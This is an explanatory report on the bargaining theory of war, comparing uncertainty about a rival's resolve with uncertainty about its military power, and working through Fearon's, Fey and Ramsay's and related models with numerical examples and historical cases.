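# Uncertainty about resolve and uncertainty about military power as causes of war

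## Why uncertainty can turn a dispute into a war

In the bargaining theory of war, political scientists treat war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a strip of territory, and each could try to take it by force. Fighting kills people and destroys property whoever wins, so both have a reason to settle beforehand. The theory is an attempt to explain why they sometimes do not, and one of its main answers is uncertainty. A government may be unsure of its rival's material power, meaning the forces, weapons, economy and plans that affect who would win. It may also be unsure of its rival's resolve, which is roughly how willing the rival is to fight for the prize. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, calls this view of war the modern paradigm.

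The standard statement of the theory is Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon argued that even if both sides expect to gain more from a war than they lose, they would do better to reach the same final outcome without fighting. Many scholars had thought that such expectations were enough to explain a war. Since leaders know beforehand that war will have costs, Fearon wanted to explain why they fail to agree in advance on terms that would avoid them. The lack of a world government to prevent them from using force explains only why they can fight. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others bear the costs. He thought both were important, but wanted to know whether war could still happen without them.

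### The bargaining range

Suppose State A and State B dispute a prize worth 1. A peaceful settlement gives State A a share x and State B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, State A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. The expected costs of fighting are cA for State A and cB for State B. War is therefore worth p − cA to State A and 1 − p − cB to State B.

State A prefers peace whenever x is larger than p − cA. State B prefers peace whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, whenever x is smaller than p + cB. Any division between p − cA and p + cB, the bargaining range, is therefore better for both sides than war. The range has width cA + cB, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

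Suppose that p is 0.6 and that both costs are 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 beats war for both. If they split the prize 0.6 to 0.4, each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting, and the two gains together equal the 0.2 that war would have destroyed.

The result needs three assumptions. First, there must be one true value of p, even if nobody knows it. Second, leaders must not be risk-seeking, meaning that they must like half the prize for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Third, the states must be able to divide the prize finely. This last assumption is the easiest to doubt. The quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and a throne is hard to divide. Fearon thinks that states can usually get round such obstacles with payments or by linking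 one issue to another, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Where they cannot, he suspects that domestic politics is more to blame than the nature of the prize. This is his judgement, supported by examples, and he concedes that nationalism has made territory harder to trade than it was for eighteenth-century princes.

So a bargain exists, but the two states have to find it, and its limits depend on numbers they may not know. In this model, p stands for power and c, the cost of war, stands for resolve. Suppose A is sure that p is 0.6 but thinks B's cost could be either 0.1 or 0.3. The top of the range is then either 0.7 or 0.9, while the bottom stays at 0.5 because A's own prospects in a war are the same in both cases. Now suppose A knows both costs are 0.1 but thinks p could be 0.5 or 0.7, depending on how good B's army is. The range is then either 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.6 to 0.8.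 Both ends change with p, so A no longer knows what a war would be worth even to itself.

### What resolve means

The cost c measures a state's willingness to fight because it is a share of what the state thinks the prize is worth. A low c means high resolve. Suppose a government expects a war to do what it considers 10 billion dollars' worth of damage. If it values the prize at 100 billion, c is 0.1. If it values the prize at 20 billion, the same damage makes c equal to 0.5, and at p = 0.6 the war is barely worth fighting. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), describe dividing the cost by the value of the prize as the step that lets one number stand for both the cost of fighting and how much a state cares. As Fearon notes, two states with little to gain from each other would have high values of c even if neither expected much damage.

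Outside the models, "resolve" has several meanings, which Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro distinguish in a footnote to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). Some scholars mean something close to c, a quantity that follows from the value of the stakes, the balance of forces and the costs of war. Others, especially those who study how democracies react to casualties, mean a willingness to endure loss. This report calls this cost tolerance, the amount of loss a state will bear before it gives in. It is related to c, but c is the loss a state expects, relative to the prize. Cost tolerance has no separate effect in the simple model above, because war there is a single draw with a winner and a loser, so neither state can stop halfway.

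Resolve can also mean a personal trait. Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Resolve in International Politics* (2016) that patience, attitudes to risk, concern for honour and self-control shape how people compare what they would lose by fighting with what they would lose by backing down. In a later lecture, Kertzer (2019) described resolve as an interaction between such traits and the situation, so two leaders facing the same stakes may differ in resolve.

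Last, resolve can mean a government's current intention to stand firm in a particular dispute. This intention can change with the government's beliefs about the other side. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* describes how such changes can reinforce each other. If State A comes to think that State B is more resolved, A's resolve may fall, and B's may rise in response.

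These meanings of resolve require different evidence. An outsider can learn something about the stakes from maps and trade figures, and something about a leader's temperament from a biography, but an intention may not be recorded anywhere and may change within a week.

### Private information and the incentive to mislead

Private information is what one side knows about itself and the other does not. A government knows its own war plans, and has a better idea than outsiders of how much it cares about a border. Game theorists model this by assuming that State B could be one of several types, such as one with high costs of war and one with low costs, and that State A cannot tell which type it faces.

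The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon objected that two fully rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of each side's chance of winning. If they disagree, either one knows something the other does not, or at least one has reasoned badly about a complicated matter, which Fearon counts as a separate explanation. He also pointed out that states can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight, if one demands too much because it has misjudged how willing the other is to resist.

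But ignorance alone does not explain a war either, because A could ask B how it views war. Both sides would gain from an honest exchange of information, since it would show them where the bargaining range lies, but each side also wants the better end of that range. In the earlier case, where p is 0.6 and B's cost is 0.1 or 0.3, suppose A would demand 0.7 if B claimed to be ready for war and 0.9 if B admitted to being reluctant. The reluctant type would then make the same claim as the ready one, to give up 0.7 instead of 0.9, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proved more generally that, as long as A does not choose among its demands at random, it will make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had said nothing.

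His main example is July 1914. On the 21st the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The statement had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until the 29th, when backing off had become much harder.

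States are sometimes tempted to hide their strength. Just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Japan could hardly have shared this information, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere assertions about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

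Fearon's article has stronger evidence for resolve than for power. He admits that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealed strength. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should have concluded that their own chances in a war were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, whereas leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

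A state can make its claims of resolve more credible by taking an action that a less resolved state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public threat that would be embarrassing to drop. Some of these actions are convincing partly because they raise the risk of war. Talk alone may also convey more than the proof suggests if the proof's assumptions change. Trager argues in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that a large demand can itself be informative. If Austria could have had a smaller concession without fighting but asks for more, an observer may infer that it is prepared to fight for more. One condition is that both sides share in what they save by avoiding war, as can happen when they can divide the prize only into large pieces. The model above does not meet this condition, because A leaves B with only enough to keep the peace.

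Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, collects cases in which governments credibly revealed their military power with little disadvantage to themselves. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria to get better terms. A treaty is easier to reveal than a plan of attack because it remains nearly as useful after the other side has read it.

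States also create some of their private information. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start with no secrets and invest in their forces before they bargain. Each gains by keeping the other uncertain about exactly how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, political scientists at Caltech, point out that states also spend money to learn their own capabilities and the domestic political costs a war would bring. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. A government that has not done this work may have a poor idea of its own c, let alone its rival's.

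### Private and interdependent values

A secret about B's costs affects State A differently from a secret about B's army, and economists who study auctions have names for the difference. Bidders have private values when one bidder's opinion of the goods does not change what they are worth to another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020), gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. If you learn that another bidder would pay a large sum for the dinner, you may expect to lose, but the dinner is still worth the same to you.

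Values are interdependent when a rival's hidden knowledge would change what the thing is worth to you. Suppose you are bidding for a house and another bidder has seen plans for a motorway behind the garden. The plans affect the house's value to you as well as to her, so if she suddenly drops out, the house may be worth less than you thought.

The formulas for war show the same contrast. B's cost does not appear in A's expected payoff from war, p − cA, so if B's only secret is its cost, the states have private values for war. But p appears in both sides' payoffs, so if B's strength is secret, A is also missing information about its own prospects. Fey and Ramsay show that a peaceful bargain is harder to reach when the uncertainty is about strength than when it is about cost, and they give a historical example of each. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German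 armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

### Commitment problems and the limits of information

The other main cause of war in this theory is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it later. For example, a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger. Better information does not help, since both sides may already fully know each other's power and resolve, and know that the promise would not hold.

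Better analysis could matter a great deal for the remaining wars, those that begin in ignorance. Budgets, satellite pictures, shipping records and speeches are open to anyone, and an AI system that could interpret them better than any human analyst might give a government a much closer estimate of p. Some of what determines an adversary's resolve also exists already and could be discovered, such as the value of the stakes or a leader's habits. But some of it may depend on choices the leader has yet to make, in which case even the leader does not know it yet.

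## Uncertainty about the other side's costs of war

The ultimatum game is the simplest model of how war can start when one state does not know how much the other minds fighting. State A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the two states go to war if State B refuses. Fearon used this model in his 1995 article.

Suppose both states know that p is 0.6 and that A's cost of war is 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A. B also knows its own cost, but A knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

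If A demands x, B can give in and keep 1 − x, or fight and expect 0.4 − cB. B therefore accepts when its cost is at least x − 0.6. Every type of B accepts a demand of 0.6, including the type whose cost is zero, which is indifferent and accepts by assumption. If A demands 0.7, the types with costs below 0.1 refuse. These are a quarter of the possible types, so the chance of war is 25%.

A's expected payoff is its demand times the chance that B accepts, plus 0.5 times the chance of war:

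x × (1 − x)/0.4 + 0.5 × (x − 0.6)/0.4

| A's demand | Types of B that fight | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | costs below 0.10 | 25% | 0.650 |
| 0.75 | costs below 0.15 | 37.5% | 0.656 |
| 0.80 | costs below 0.20 | 50% | 0.650 |
| 0.90 | costs below 0.30 | 75% | 0.600 |
| 1.00 | all | 100% | 0.500 |

A's best demand is 0.75. If A raises its demand by 0.01, it gains 0.01 whenever B still accepts, but the chance of war rises by 2.5 percentage points, and if war occurs, A loses the difference between its demand and 0.5. Starting from 0.6, the expected gain is about 0.01 and the expected loss about 0.0025, so A should demand more. At 0.75, B accepts 62.5% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.00625, which equals the expected loss of 0.025 × 0.25. Above 0.75, the expected loss is larger than the expected gain.

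Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. A knows which demand would certainly keep the peace but makes a bigger one, because it expects to gain more from a better deal with reluctant types than to lose from fighting resolved ones. A demands less when its own cost of war is higher. If that cost were 0.3 instead of 0.1, its best demand would be 0.65 and the risk of war would fall to 12.5%. At a cost of 0.4 or more, A would make the safe demand.

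Better information about B's cost would also lower the risk of war. Suppose A's intelligence service could tell it only whether B's cost was above or below 0.2. If the cost was above 0.2, A would demand 0.8 and B would always accept. If it was below, A would demand 0.65 and fight a quarter of the time. The overall chance of war would drop from 37.5% to 12.5%. If A knew the cost exactly, it would demand just as much as B was willing to give up, and there would be no war. But B would then keep only 0.2 of the prize on average, compared with about 0.28 when its cost was secret. So B has a reason to keep its cost secret even though doing so can cause a war.

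### Results that hold for every bargaining procedure

Besides issuing ultimatums, real governments can make counteroffers, send envoys, call in a mediator or mobilise troops halfway through the talks. A small change in a model's bargaining rules can overturn its conclusions. Fey and Ramsay complained that the theory had come to resemble "a collection of theoretical anecdotes". They used the revelation principle, a theorem the economist Roger Myerson published in 1979, to look for results that would hold under any bargaining procedure.

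Suppose two states are about to bargain by some complicated procedure, and each has a plan for what to do if its cost of war is low and what to do if it is high. If the plans are in equilibrium, neither state, whatever its cost, could do better by acting differently. A clerk could then replace the whole procedure. Each state would privately tell the clerk its cost, and the clerk would work out what two states with those costs would have done in the original bargaining and announce the result.

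A state that lies to the clerk gets what it would have got by imitating another type in the original bargaining. Because the plans were in equilibrium, no state could gain from such imitation, so neither can gain by lying to the clerk. When both tell the truth, the clerk produces the same wars and settlements as the original bargaining did.

For any bargaining procedure, there is a hypothetical clerk to whom both states would tell the truth and who would produce the same outcomes. So if no such clerk could produce a certain pattern of outcomes, no bargaining procedure can.

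Fey and Ramsay illustrate the principle with a small crisis game. A can challenge B or leave things as they are. If A challenges, B gives in or resists, and if B resists, A backs down or fights. Let p be 0.6 again, and suppose each state's cost is either 0.1 or 1.5, with equal probability. A cost of 1.5 means war would do more damage than the prize is worth. In one equilibrium, A always challenges, B resists only if its cost is low, and if B resists, A fights only if its own cost is low.

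The clerk for this game would announce a war if both states reported low costs. If B reported a high cost, the clerk would give A the prize. If only A reported a high cost, B would keep the prize. A low-cost A that tells the truth wins the prize half the time and otherwise fights a war worth 0.5, for an average of 0.75. It would get only 0.5 by claiming a high cost. A high-cost A gets 0.5 by telling the truth and 0.05 by lying, because the lie would sometimes lead to a war that is worse for it than going without the prize. By the same check, B has no reason to lie either.

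### Why resolved states run more risk

From this starting point Fey and Ramsay show that, when both sides know p, a type with a lower cost of war faces at least as high a risk of war as a type with a higher cost, and has at least as high an expected payoff. The argument is short. A state's cost affects its payoff only if there is a war. Suppose that acting like a low-cost type leads to war with probability πL and that acting like a high-cost type leads to war with probability πH. Let SL and SH be what the two ways of acting earn before subtracting the cost of fighting. If neither type wants to imitate the other, then:

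SL − πL × cL ≥ SH − πH × cL

SH − πH × cH ≥ SL − πL × cH

Adding the two inequalities gives (πL − πH) × (cH − cL) ≥ 0. Because cH is greater than cL, πL must be at least as large as πH. A low-cost type's payoff must also be at least as high as a high-cost type's, because the low-cost type can always imitate the high-cost type and loses less if war comes.

The ultimatum example fits the pattern, since types of B with costs below 0.15 always fight and the rest never do. The payoff is 0.40 for a type with no cost, falls as the cost rises, and levels off at 0.25. Fey and Ramsay find the same pattern in models that look quite different, including one in which two states try to outwait each other. In that model, a low-cost state waits for a time and then attacks, while a high-cost state eventually gives up.

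The political scientist Jeffrey Banks had used this kind of analysis in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* (1990) for crises in which only one side has a secret. He also found that more resolved types run at least as much risk of war as less resolved ones, and he showed that they get terms at least as good when the crisis ends in a settlement. Fey and Ramsay could not guarantee the second result when both sides have secrets.

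### The price of a guaranteed peace

Fey and Ramsay prove that if both sides know p, at least one procedure still keeps the peace, whatever the two states' costs are. In their example, an arbitrator offers each state a share equal to its chance of winning, which here is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. War would give A 0.5 and B 0.4 minus its cost, so neither can gain by refusing. The agreement is voluntary, since either side may choose war instead. The arbitrator does not have to enforce it or find out what war would cost either state.

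A procedure that always keeps the peace cannot reward a state for having a low cost of war. If it gave resolved (low-cost) types of B a bigger share than reluctant types, a reluctant B could act resolved and collect the bigger share without risking war. So every type of B must expect the same share, and the same holds for A.

Each state's share must be large enough to satisfy its most resolved type. If B might have a cost of zero, B must get at least 0.4, because that type could expect 0.4 from fighting. If A might also have a cost of zero, A must get at least 0.6. These two shares add up to the whole prize, so each state must expect a share exactly equal to its chance of winning. The running example allows a small range of divisions because B knows that A's cost is 0.1, so any fixed division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.6 would keep the peace.

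A resolved state can therefore do better than a reluctant one only if there is some risk of war. Under A's ultimatum, the chance of war is 37.5%, and B gets 0.40 if its cost of war is zero and 0.25 if its cost is 0.4. Under the arbitrator, B gets 0.40 in both cases. The reluctant type gains because it receives as much as the most resolved type could have won by fighting.

A does worse under arbitration, getting 0.60 instead of the about 0.656 it gets from its ultimatum, so it may well refuse arbitration. B's average payoff is 0.40 under arbitration and 0.278 under the ultimatum. The ultimatum therefore raises A's payoff by 0.056 and lowers B's by 0.122, and the difference of 0.066 is what the wars destroy on average.

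B cannot solve this by offering A a slightly better fixed division. If the arbitrator gave A 0.656, types of B with costs below 0.056 would rather fight, so there would be a 14% chance of war. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel 2019) proves that when only one state has a secret and either may choose war, the other state can do no better than make its best take-it-or-leave-it demand. So 0.656 is the most A could expect in this example from any form of negotiation.

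So it matters who chooses the procedure, because almost every type of B would welcome the arbitrator and A would not. Fey and Ramsay call the mere existence of a peaceful procedure "not a very satisfying result", and they leave open how states would bargain over which procedure to use. For a mediator, the result is encouraging mainly when the state with more influence over the terms has some other reason to accept a plain division, such as its own high cost of war.

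### Second offers and the order of moves

It seems strange that A fights in the ultimatum game after B refuses the demand of 0.75. A learns from the refusal that B's cost is below 0.15. If A then lowered its demand to 0.6, every remaining type of B would accept, and A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war.

Fey and Kenkel find that A makes the same first demand, with the same risk of war, even if it can keep making new offers. If B expected a better offer after refusing, types reluctant to fight would refuse too. A would then learn nothing from a refusal and would have no more reason to be generous than at the start. Delay lowers payoffs in this model, so types that are going to fight do so at once. The outcome is also the same if A can take back an offer, a result that Fey and Kenkel credit to Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2013).

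Letting the two sides take turns making offers does not help much either, under the same assumptions. Fey and Kenkel show that, barring mixed strategies, B either accepts A's first offer or goes to war immediately. In a market, a seller can start with a high price and lower it over time, because a keen buyer loses more by waiting than a lukewarm one. But in a crisis, B's hidden cost affects only the value of war. Every type of B values a given peaceful share equally, so waiting does not separate resolved types from reluctant ones.

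Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, objected to this pattern because many real crises end peacefully after several rounds of offers and counteroffers, and because it is hard to see why a state would start a wasteful war when it could make another proposal. They changed the rules so that either state could go to war in any round. In the usual model of alternating offers, a state cannot attack in a round when it is making the proposal, so a resolved B that dislikes A's offer must fight now or give up the option for a round. Under the new rules, B can make a counteroffer and still attack if A rejects it.

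With this change, Leventoğlu and Tarar found equilibria without war, as long as the dissatisfied state was not too impatient. Either both types of the state with the secret accept the first offer, or both reject it and make the same counteroffer, which the other side accepts. The two types receive the same payoff, as Fey and Ramsay's result requires. Leventoğlu and Tarar's model had only two types and one state with a secret, but they guessed that a peaceful equilibrium would survive with many types on both sides, and that the states would divide the prize at p, perhaps after some delay. Fey and Ramsay showed that if costs can be as low as zero and such an equilibrium exists, the states must divide the prize at p without delay.

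Leventoğlu and Tarar disagree with Fey and Kenkel partly because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, both states keep what they already have while they negotiate, so a slow settlement wastes nothing. The better assumption depends on the dispute. Two governments arguing over an uninhabited island can probably let the talks run for years, while a blockaded port loses money every day.

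Which state makes the demand can matter even more. Suppose B makes the ultimatum in the running example. It knows that war is worth 0.5 to A, so it offers A 0.5 and keeps 0.5. A accepts, and there is no war whatever B's cost is. The 37.5% risk of war arose because the state that knew less made the ultimatum.

### How the results fare outside the model

Fey and Kenkel also studied ultimatums in 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007, recording whether anyone had made a specific demand with a deadline, backed by a threat of force. After they controlled for such things as the kind of issue and the involvement of major powers, crises with an ultimatum were slightly less likely to end in war, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier scholars had expected ultimatums to make war more likely because such demands leave so little room for compromise.

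Fey and Kenkel argue that states choose the bargaining procedure that suits them best, and that several procedures can have the same outcome as the best ultimatum. This fits the data, but so do other explanations. For example, governments may prefer to issue ultimatums to opponents they expect to give in, which would hide any danger in the ultimatum itself. Fey and Kenkel also say that their theory does not predict what would happen if someone forced states to use a different procedure.

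A more serious difficulty is that "every procedure" covers only those that end in either a settlement or a war. Governments also impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks and carry out limited air strikes. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram 2023) adds such actions to the model and finds that the link between resolve and the risk of war can reverse.

In one example, a rival has done something harmful and a state must decide how to respond. A weak type would get 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited strike, so it goes to war. A strong type would get 0.2 from war but 0.3 from a limited strike, so it chooses the strike, even though it would gain more from war than the weak type would. Without the limited option, both types would have fought, as the standard theory predicts.

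Kenkel and Schram's historical case is the Syrian nuclear reactor that Israel discovered in 2006. Israeli leaders saw a nuclear-armed Syria as a threat to their country's existence, so the older models would have implied a high risk of war. But Israel also had a secret electronic way to blind Syria's air defences. It used this to bomb the reactor in a single raid and did not need a larger war.

The reversal happens only if whatever raises a state's payoff from war raises its payoff from limited action by more. Secret military tools may do this, but secret political motives may not. A leader who hopes that a war will rally voters has more to gain from fighting, but may get little credit for a new tariff. In that case the more warlike types still fight more, as in the standard theory, though they can end up worse off than the less warlike ones. In an example from Kenkel and Schram, a weak type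 gets 0.5 from limited action, while a strong type would get only 0.3 from it and so goes to war, which gives it 0.4. An analyst who has correctly judged that a government is resolved would therefore also need to know what else it could do, and whether its reasons for fighting make those alternatives more or less appealing.

The argument so far also assumes that both sides know p. The arbitrator can ignore the states' costs because it can divide the prize at a value of p on which both sides agree. If only B knows the quality of its army, the two sides have no agreed value of p. Fey and Ramsay show that in this case, when the costs of war are low enough, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace.

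## Uncertainty about who would win

Suppose now that both states know what a war would cost, but only B knows how likely each is to win. The political scientist William Reed published a model of this kind in 2003, and Fey and Ramsay use it as an example. A knows only that p, its own chance of winning, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A low p means B is strong. War would cost each side 0.05, for a total of 0.1.

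Before any bargaining, A expects to win half the time, so war is worth 0.45 to it. B's response to an offer changes this estimate. Suppose A demands 0.65. B gets 0.35 by giving in and 0.95 − p by fighting, where p is A's chance of winning, so B gives in only if p is at least 0.6. If B refuses, A learns that p is between 0.3 and 0.6. A's chance of winning is then 0.45 on average, and war is worth only 0.40 to it. If B accepts, A learns that it would have won about 65% of the time. By contrast, with hidden costs, a refusal did not change A's own prospects in a war.

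The arbitrator could always keep the peace when costs were hidden, but he cannot do the same here because he would have to ask B what p is. Every type of B would answer 0.3, because B gets more when p is lower.

### The threshold for a guaranteed peace

If the costs of war are low enough, no other procedure can rule out war either. The strongest type of B, which knows that p is 0.3, expects 0.65 from war, so a settlement must give it at least that much. As with hidden costs, weaker types can safely imitate the strongest if there is never a war, so they must all expect at least 0.65 too. A must get at least 0.45 on average, because it can always fight instead. These shares add up to 1.10, but the prize is worth only 1.

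Telling A something about B through the procedure would not help. A would settle for less if it learned that B was strong and insist on more if it learned that B was weak, so A's minimum share, averaged over all the types of B, is 0.45 however much the procedure reveals.

Fey and Ramsay prove the general result for two states that may both have secrets. Let PA be the chance of victory that the strongest type of A expects, averaged over all the types of B it might face. Let PB be A's chance of victory as the strongest type of B sees it, averaged over all the types of A. The threshold is the difference between these two estimates:

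c̄ = PA − PB

Some procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if and only if cA + cB is at least c̄.

In Reed's model, A has no private information, so PA is the average chance of 0.5. PB is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.2, and total costs of 0.1 are below it. If the costs were 0.15 for each side, for a total of 0.3, the strongest B would need at least 0.55 and A would need at least 0.35. Any fixed division that gave A between 0.35 and 0.45 would then keep the peace.

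The threshold is the gap between the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning when each side is its most confident type. Suppose each state has a secret weapon programme that raises its own chance of winning by anything from 0 to 0.2, and that A's chance would otherwise be 0.5. The A with the best weapons expects B's weapons to be average, so it puts its own chance at 0.6. The B with the best weapons likewise puts A's chance at 0.4, so the threshold is again 0.2. If these two states fought, their weapons would cancel out and A's chance would be 0.5, but neither state would know that.

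The formula does not depend on how the sides bargain, so it makes no difference who speaks first or whether there is a mediator. Fey and Ramsay add that the result still holds if fighting can be indecisive and lead to further talks.

A subsidy from a third party can make a peaceful settlement possible. In the first case, the two sides' minimum shares add up to 0.1 more than the prize, so a third party that added 0.1 could give A its 0.45 and B its 0.65. In general, the subsidy must be at least c̄ − (cA + cB). Since the third party cannot tell the types of B apart either, it must pay weak types as much as strong ones. When the costs of war are low and the uncertainty is great, the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize. Fey and Ramsay see this as support for the view that the world is more peaceful when one dominant power is willing to pay for peace.

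Some results about hidden costs also hold for hidden strength. A stronger type never does worse than a weaker one, and it can do better only if there is some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay use this to simplify a model by Alastair Smith, in which a government announces that it will defend a smaller ally. If war never happened, every type of government would have to do equally well, including at the next election, so voters and enemies could learn nothing from the announcement.

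When costs are hidden, the risk of war never falls as a state becomes more resolved. Fey and Ramsay can show less about hidden strength, however: only that there may be a group of weak types that never fight and a group of strong types that always do. For the types in between, the risk need not rise steadily with strength.

### The best ultimatum against a rival of unknown strength

A peaceful procedure is of little use if A prefers a different procedure. In Reed's model, A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. To get agreement from every B with p at or above some level, A demands that level plus B's cost. The table shows what A can expect when total costs are 0.1 or 0.3, split equally between the two sides.

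| Types of B that fight | Chance of war | A's payoff if costs total 0.1 | A's payoff if costs total 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.3500 | 0.4500 |
| p below 0.4 | 25% | 0.4125 | 0.4625 |
| p below 0.5 | 50% | 0.4500 | 0.4500 |
| p below 0.6 | 75% | 0.4625 | 0.4125 |
| all | 100% | 0.4500 | 0.3500 |

When costs total 0.1, A's best demand is 0.65, and war follows 75% of the time. A would even prefer guaranteed war to the safe demand, which is too small because even the strongest B must be willing to accept it.

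The risk of war is high because A loses little by demanding more. If A raises its demand by 0.01, the chance of war rises by 2.5 percentage points. The types of B that now refuse were almost indifferent between giving in and fighting, so A loses only the two sides' combined costs of war, 0.1, by fighting them. With hidden costs, this loss grew as A demanded more. Here it stays at 0.1, so A keeps raising its demand until only a quarter of the types accept.

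When costs total 0.3, a peaceful procedure exists, but A does best by demanding 0.55, which leads to war 25% of the time. A's average payoff is then 0.4625, which is 0.0125 more than the most it could get from a division that always kept the peace. B's average payoff falls from 0.55 under that division to 0.4625.

A could not do better than an ultimatum by bargaining in some other way, because Fey and Kenkel's result about ultimatums covers hidden strength as well as hidden costs. Under any procedure, all the types of B that settle must receive the same terms, and types too strong to accept those terms fight, just as they do after an ultimatum. The result does not apply if the states' actions during the crisis change their chances in the war, as a surprise attack would.

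When p is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, the chance of war under A's best ultimatum is 1 − (cA + cB)/w, or zero if the costs are larger than w. The threshold for a guaranteed peace is half of w. The formula gives a rough idea of how good A's intelligence would have to be. If A learned from spies, or from an AI system reading public data, only whether p was above or below 0.5, the range would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2. With total costs of 0.1, the chance of war would fall from 75% to 50%. It would reach zero once A could place p within a range of 0.1, and if the costs were lower, the estimate would have to be more precise.

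### Which side knows, and which side sets the terms

When B's secret was its cost, there was no war if B made the ultimatum instead of A. If B's secret is its strength, war can still happen when B makes the ultimatum, because A cannot tell whether the offer is fair without knowing p, and B would like A to think that p is low.

In *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, Leventoğlu (2022) compares the two cases. The state that sets the terms may choose any bargaining procedure. It is satisfied with the status quo, while the other state would rather fight than accept it. Suppose, for example, that p is 0.3 if B is strong and 0.7 if B is weak, that B is equally likely to be either, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

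If A sets the terms, it can demand 0.35, which both types accept, or 0.75, which only the weak type accepts. The larger demand gives A more on average unless the probability that B is strong is at least 0.8. Here that probability is 0.5, so A demands 0.75 and the chance of war is 50%.

If B sets the terms, a strong B offers A 0.25, which is what war against a strong B is worth to A. A weak B ought to offer 0.65, but it would rather pass for strong by offering 0.25 too. It gains nothing by pretending, because A refuses the low offer 80% of the time. A weak B that offers 0.65 keeps 0.35. If it offered 0.25, it would keep 0.75 20% of the time and otherwise fight a war worth 0.25 to B, which also averages 0.35. A strong B fights 80% of the time, and the overall chance of war is 40%.

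In this second case, a strong B accepts the risk of war because a low offer would not be believable without it. Neither side is gambling for a better deal. Leventoğlu finds that the risk disappears if B is very likely to be strong. At a probability of 0.9, for example, A's average chance of winning is 0.34, so both types of B can offer 0.29 and A accepts without learning which one it faces. There would also be no war if A set the terms, because A would make the safe demand.

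A plain ultimatum game also has equilibria in which a weak B sometimes bluffs, and some scholars have used these to explain wars. Leventoğlu shows that if B could choose the procedure, it would not choose one with this outcome. She assumes that one side has complete control over the procedure, so her two cases are best read as extremes. They suggest that war is somewhat less likely if the better-informed side makes the proposals, but this removes much less of the danger when the private information is about strength than when it is about the cost of fighting.

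### Can both sides be optimistic?

Blainey explained war as the result of two sides disagreeing about their relative strength. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. Two governments are mutually optimistic if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, even if only one of them expects to win. If the excess is larger than the total cost of war, no division of the prize looks better than war to both of them.

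Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational governments could not go to war for this reason. They illustrate this with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. With a 4, Alice might think the odds favour her. But Bob will also bet only if he has a good number, say 4 or more, and then her 4 cannot win. She therefore needs at least a 5. Bob can work this out too, so he will not bet with a 4 either, and then a 5 cannot win. That leaves only the sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and lose their fees, so nobody bets. In the same way, a government that sees its rival ready to fight should suspect that the rival has had favourable reports about its army, and should lower its estimate of its own chances.

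Fey and Ramsay assumed that war, like a bet, needs two willing sides. In their model, war happens only if both sides stand firm, and either side can have a settlement instead. They wanted a setting in which war could not happen without mutual optimism, so that they could test whether mutual optimism was enough to cause it. They did not think that every crisis was like this.

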